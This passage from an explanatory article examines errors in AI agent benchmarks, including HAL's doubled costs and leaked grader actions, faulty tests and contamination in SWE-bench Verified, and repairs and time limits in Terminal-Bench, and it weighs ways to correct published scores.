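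Liu found two more errors in HAL's data. HAL reports each run's cost as well as its accuracy. When one program calls a model through another, HAL's logging software can record the same call twice, and HAL counted both entries. The reported cost was exactly double the real cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, HAL's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when the real cost was $74.99.

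Because the doubling depended on the harness and the model's provider, it distorted cost comparisons between agents. A uniform doubling would have left their relative costs unchanged. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, all ten runs with one harness had correct costs, while most runs with two others showed about twice the real amount. Anyone comparing the first harness with the other two would have seen a large saving that was partly or wholly an accounting error. The logs allow an exact correction, but readers can't tell from the published figure that it needs one.

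The other error affects the records. To find out what the database should look like, the grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment added these steps to the list of the agent's actions, and HAL published the combined list. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions.

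A developer who trained a model on these records would partly be training it on the answer key. Deleting the end of each list wouldn't remove all of the grader's steps, because they sometimes come in the middle, so Liu had to match each action to the tool calls in the model's original output. The re-grading also depended on this matching to identify which attempts the grader had reached.

Liu reported the three errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three. In notes added to the leaderboard, they state that the costs are overstated by varying amounts, that the Generalist's scores are lower bounds, and that users should remove the reference actions before studying the agents' behaviour. As of 3 November, they had not changed the archived records or recalculated the costs. The maintainers responded quickly, but anyone who had already downloaded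 the records or copied a score would not see the notes.

HAL had gone further in December 2025, when it withdrew every result from a third harness, Few-Shot, whose file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Re-grading could not have corrected those results, because the records only cover what the agents did with the examples, and nobody knows what they would have done without them.

### Re-grading as a new measurement

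Re-grading can introduce new errors. In the first version of the audit, Liu counted an attempt as graded only if the reference actions came at the end of the record. This rule missed 73 Generalist attempts in which those actions came in the middle, and Liu had to publish a correction.

Liu also studied τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that includes a command for scoring old records with new grading code. Liu re-graded the benchmark's public records under several versions of the software and got three quite different results.

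The maintainers had announced that a new version would change scores on the banking tasks, almost always upwards. Liu found no passes that became failures in the records compared. The new grader still changed the ranking, because some agents gained more than others. It reversed four of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

On the airline tasks, an update had changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old attempts, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The new criteria may well be better, but the changelog listed the fixes without mentioning that old and new scores were no longer comparable.

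On the telecom tasks, the re-grading command itself had a bug. It checked for one agent name to determine which tools to include when rebuilding the environment. Four files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the command left out the customer's tools and the replayed calls to them failed. The command printed warnings but still returned a score. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

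A sensible precaution is to test the re-grading method on attempts whose correct result is already known. Liu reran HAL's grader on 1,951 airline records that it had already scored, and every result matched. Replaying only the agent's own actions reproduced 97% of the Tool-Calling agent's results but only 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist mismatches were old passes that failed on replay, so its re-graded score of 0.43 may be slightly too low.

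### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

The airline fault only lowered scores. SWE-bench Verified had faults that lowered scores and others that raised them.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives an agent a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. It grades the agent's solution with hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. The project's developers wrote those tests to check that fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them. In one task, the report mentions only that a function ignores an option, but a solution must produce a warning with exact wording to pass. The developers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

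For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI removed any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. This excluded 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. With the same harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

Removing faulty tasks can raise a score simply because the remaining tasks are easier. OpenAI checked for this by grouping tasks by how long a developer would need to complete them. Scores rose within the groups, as they should if the removed tasks were faulty and not just hard. But some of the removed tasks were solvable, because if the chosen 500 are typical of the tasks that passed the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the tasks that failed it. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably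 too strict. It also warned that models had probably seen the projects in training, because the code was public.

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

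The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. The other seven had various problems.

The same rate may not hold for the remaining 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass, and tests that reject correct work make a task hard to pass. The audit is also a poor way to find tests that accept incomplete work, because those tests make tasks easier to pass and so would mostly be among the tasks that OpenAI did not audit.

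### Strict tests and remembered answers

An overly strict test lowers the scores of models that rely only on the task description, while contaminated training data raises scores. Both problems can affect the same task in SWE-bench Verified.

One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. A programmer who had never seen the project's fix would have little reason to choose that name, so the test in effect checks memory. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the parameter may have appeared in a later version of the software, and added it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions.

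Suppose two models are equally good programmers and each passes 376 of the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty. One also remembers enough to pass 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, and the other passes none. They score 81.4% and 75.2%. The 6.2-point gap is as large as the improvement in the best score over the previous six months.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. A judging model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

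This is good evidence that contamination happened, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, or how many passes depended on it. We can calculate the most that the strict tests could have lowered a score. If an agent scores 80.9% and all 82 faulty tests wrongly rejected its work, its corrected score would be 80.9 + 16.4 = 97.3%. We have no comparable lower limit for a score corrected for contamination. The two errors may partly cancel for one model and not for another, so a reasonable-looking score is no evidence that they do. Relaxing the tests and re-grading would correct the wrongful rejections, but removing the effect of contamination requires new tasks.

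The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, because contamination can make its rivals look better. OpenAI competes with the other companies on the leaderboard, but its published examples include its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. Weak tests let incomplete solutions pass, so correcting SWE-bench Pro could lower some scores as well as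 raise others.

### A break in the Terminal-Bench series

Repairing a benchmark makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. Terminal-Bench 2.1, announced in May 2026, includes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the repairs and report their results from running 19 agents on both versions.

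In 16 tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. Twelve no longer worked properly because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Eight allowed too little memory, time or computing power. Some tasks had more than one fault. The table shows average pass rates across agents for five of the repaired tasks.

| Task | Fault | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
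|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Test disagreed with instructions | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Disagreement and resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Test disagreed with instructions | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| mteb-retrieve | Disagreement and outside changes | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| overfull-hbox | Outside changes | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Some of the small changes are probably due to chance. The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell because a broken setup had left the original grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects.

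Taken together, the changes add about 4 points to an average agent's overall score. The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979), and no agent moved more than three places. A straight line describes the typical change:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

Suppose a company reported 70% on version 2.0 in April and 77% on version 2.1 in June. The line predicts 74.9% for an agent that had not improved, so about 5 of the 7 points could come from the repairs. The other 2 points are not firm evidence of progress, because individual agents can score well above or below the line. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, over 7 more than predicted, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve even when the grader works.

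A company with task-by-task results could instead compare the two agents on the 61 tasks that did not change. At a 70% pass rate, using only these tasks raises the standard error of a score from 4.9 to just 5.9 points. The tasks are easier on average, so the new scores would not match the published ones, but they would be comparable with each other.

Even scores on version 2.0 alone may not be comparable with each other. The twelve tasks that depended on outside software or websites broke at various times after release, so they could have behaved differently for the same agent tested early in the year and again in April.

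### Time limits are part of the instrument

Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in one harness to 68% in another, so a time limit, like HAL's missing grades, lowers some agents' scores much more than others'.

Under the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the simpler Terminus 2 harness. With up to 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. The original scores are still valid, since speed matters to users, but they are weak evidence that Codex lets the model solve harder problems.

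Re-grading can't correct for a tight time limit. The grader already scores whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, and 11.8% of these timed-out attempts pass. But the records don't show whether the others would have passed with more time, so the agent has to run again.

Anyone repairing a faulty task also has to decide whether to change the test or the instructions. The AI company Z.ai had earlier released its own corrected Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which it rewrote the instructions to state what the test required wherever the two conflicted. Version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the test because more explicit instructions reveal part of the answer. Both repairs are defensible, but they can produce different scores.

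### Version numbers and what they permit

Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show whether old scores still hold. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks, instructions, tools or resources have changed and the agents must run again. A change in the second number means only the grader has changed, so re-grading is enough. A change in the third number covers things like documentation, and old scores can stay.

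Version 4.0 shows why the first category is needed. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks, gave every task an eight-hour limit and removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time. Removing tasks that every agent solves lowers every score slightly, even if the agents are unchanged.

The rule also puts pinning the version of an outside package in the third category. That is safe if the package hasn't changed yet. If it has, some old scores may come from a broken task, as on overfull-hbox. Maintainers would need to check when the package changed and whether the change affected any results before letting old scores stand.

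Version 2.0.0 of τ²-bench handles this more simply, by putting the old and new results on separate tabs with a warning not to compare them.

### Choosing what to do with an old score

A leaderboard's owner has five main options after finding a fault.

| Option | What it needs | What it provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original model and harness, repaired tasks, and money for new attempts | A score on the repaired benchmark | The model may no longer be available, and new runs vary by chance |
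| Re-grade | Complete records of the old attempts, sometimes including the files the agent left behind | Corrected scores for the same attempts | It can't undo faults that changed what the agent did |
| Bound | The number of affected attempts or tasks, and the direction of the error | A range for the corrected score | The range may be too wide to rank anyone |
| Annotate | Knowledge of the fault and of which scores it affects | A warning to readers | The wrong number remains and people may copy it without the note |
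| Withdraw | Evidence that readers can't interpret the scores | Protection against misleading comparisons | The historical series ends |

Re-grading is usually the best choice when only the grader is faulty and good records survive. The agents' behaviour stays the same, so any difference in scores comes from the new grading. Re-graded scores already exist for HAL's airline test, and the leaderboard could show them beside the originals, with the grader version for each.

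If a fault affected what the agents did, they have to take the test again. Misleading instructions, for example, can lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal, and regrading its work can't show whether it could have reached the right one. But a rerun may also be unfair, because agents with web access may find solutions published after the first test.

Bounds are most useful before anyone has repaired the benchmark. They take a few minutes to calculate and may show that a ranking holds despite the fault. For example, if a fault could have changed at most 2% of one agent's results, it cannot explain a 10-point lead over an agent whose results it did not affect.

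Annotating a score works well for small errors with a known direction, but less well for contamination. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Readers can infer that the score may be too high, but not by how much. When the uncertainty is as large as the differences people want to measure, withdrawing the score is more honest than annotating it.

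### Checks that could have caught these faults

Liu proposes several checks that need only a few lines of code each. The most useful is to publish the share of attempts that the grader reached. Reporting "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped most readers from drawing conclusions about general-purpose agents. Evaluators should also publish the share of attempts affected by infrastructure failures, which can be common. In their analysis of why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues had to exclude about 27% of attempts because of problems such as crashed environments and interrupted services.

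A leaderboard can total costs using only the outermost record of each call, and report how many times larger the total would be with every record included. A ratio of exactly two is an obvious sign of double counting. Records can label each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. Re-grading software can list every task whose result changed, and stop if too many replayed actions return something different from the original. The check on replayed actions would have caught the telecom error. Liu also suggests storing a list of known errors inside each archive, so that people who download it get the corrections.

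Benchmark owners can also rerun the reference solutions regularly. If a solution that used to pass now fails, the task or its environment has changed. This would not always catch a grader that has started to accept wrong answers, so it makes sense to run a deliberately wrong solution too.

AI models can help find less obvious faults. Buchanan and colleagues had models review task files, old attempts and public complaints, and propose repairs for people to check. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this process flagged 71.4% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of its warnings were for those tasks. This comparison favors the process, because it had been used to help decide which tasks to repair.

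A more independent trial used another collection of tasks. The process flagged 14 of the 34 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. But the reviewers checked all 34 and also found a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks.
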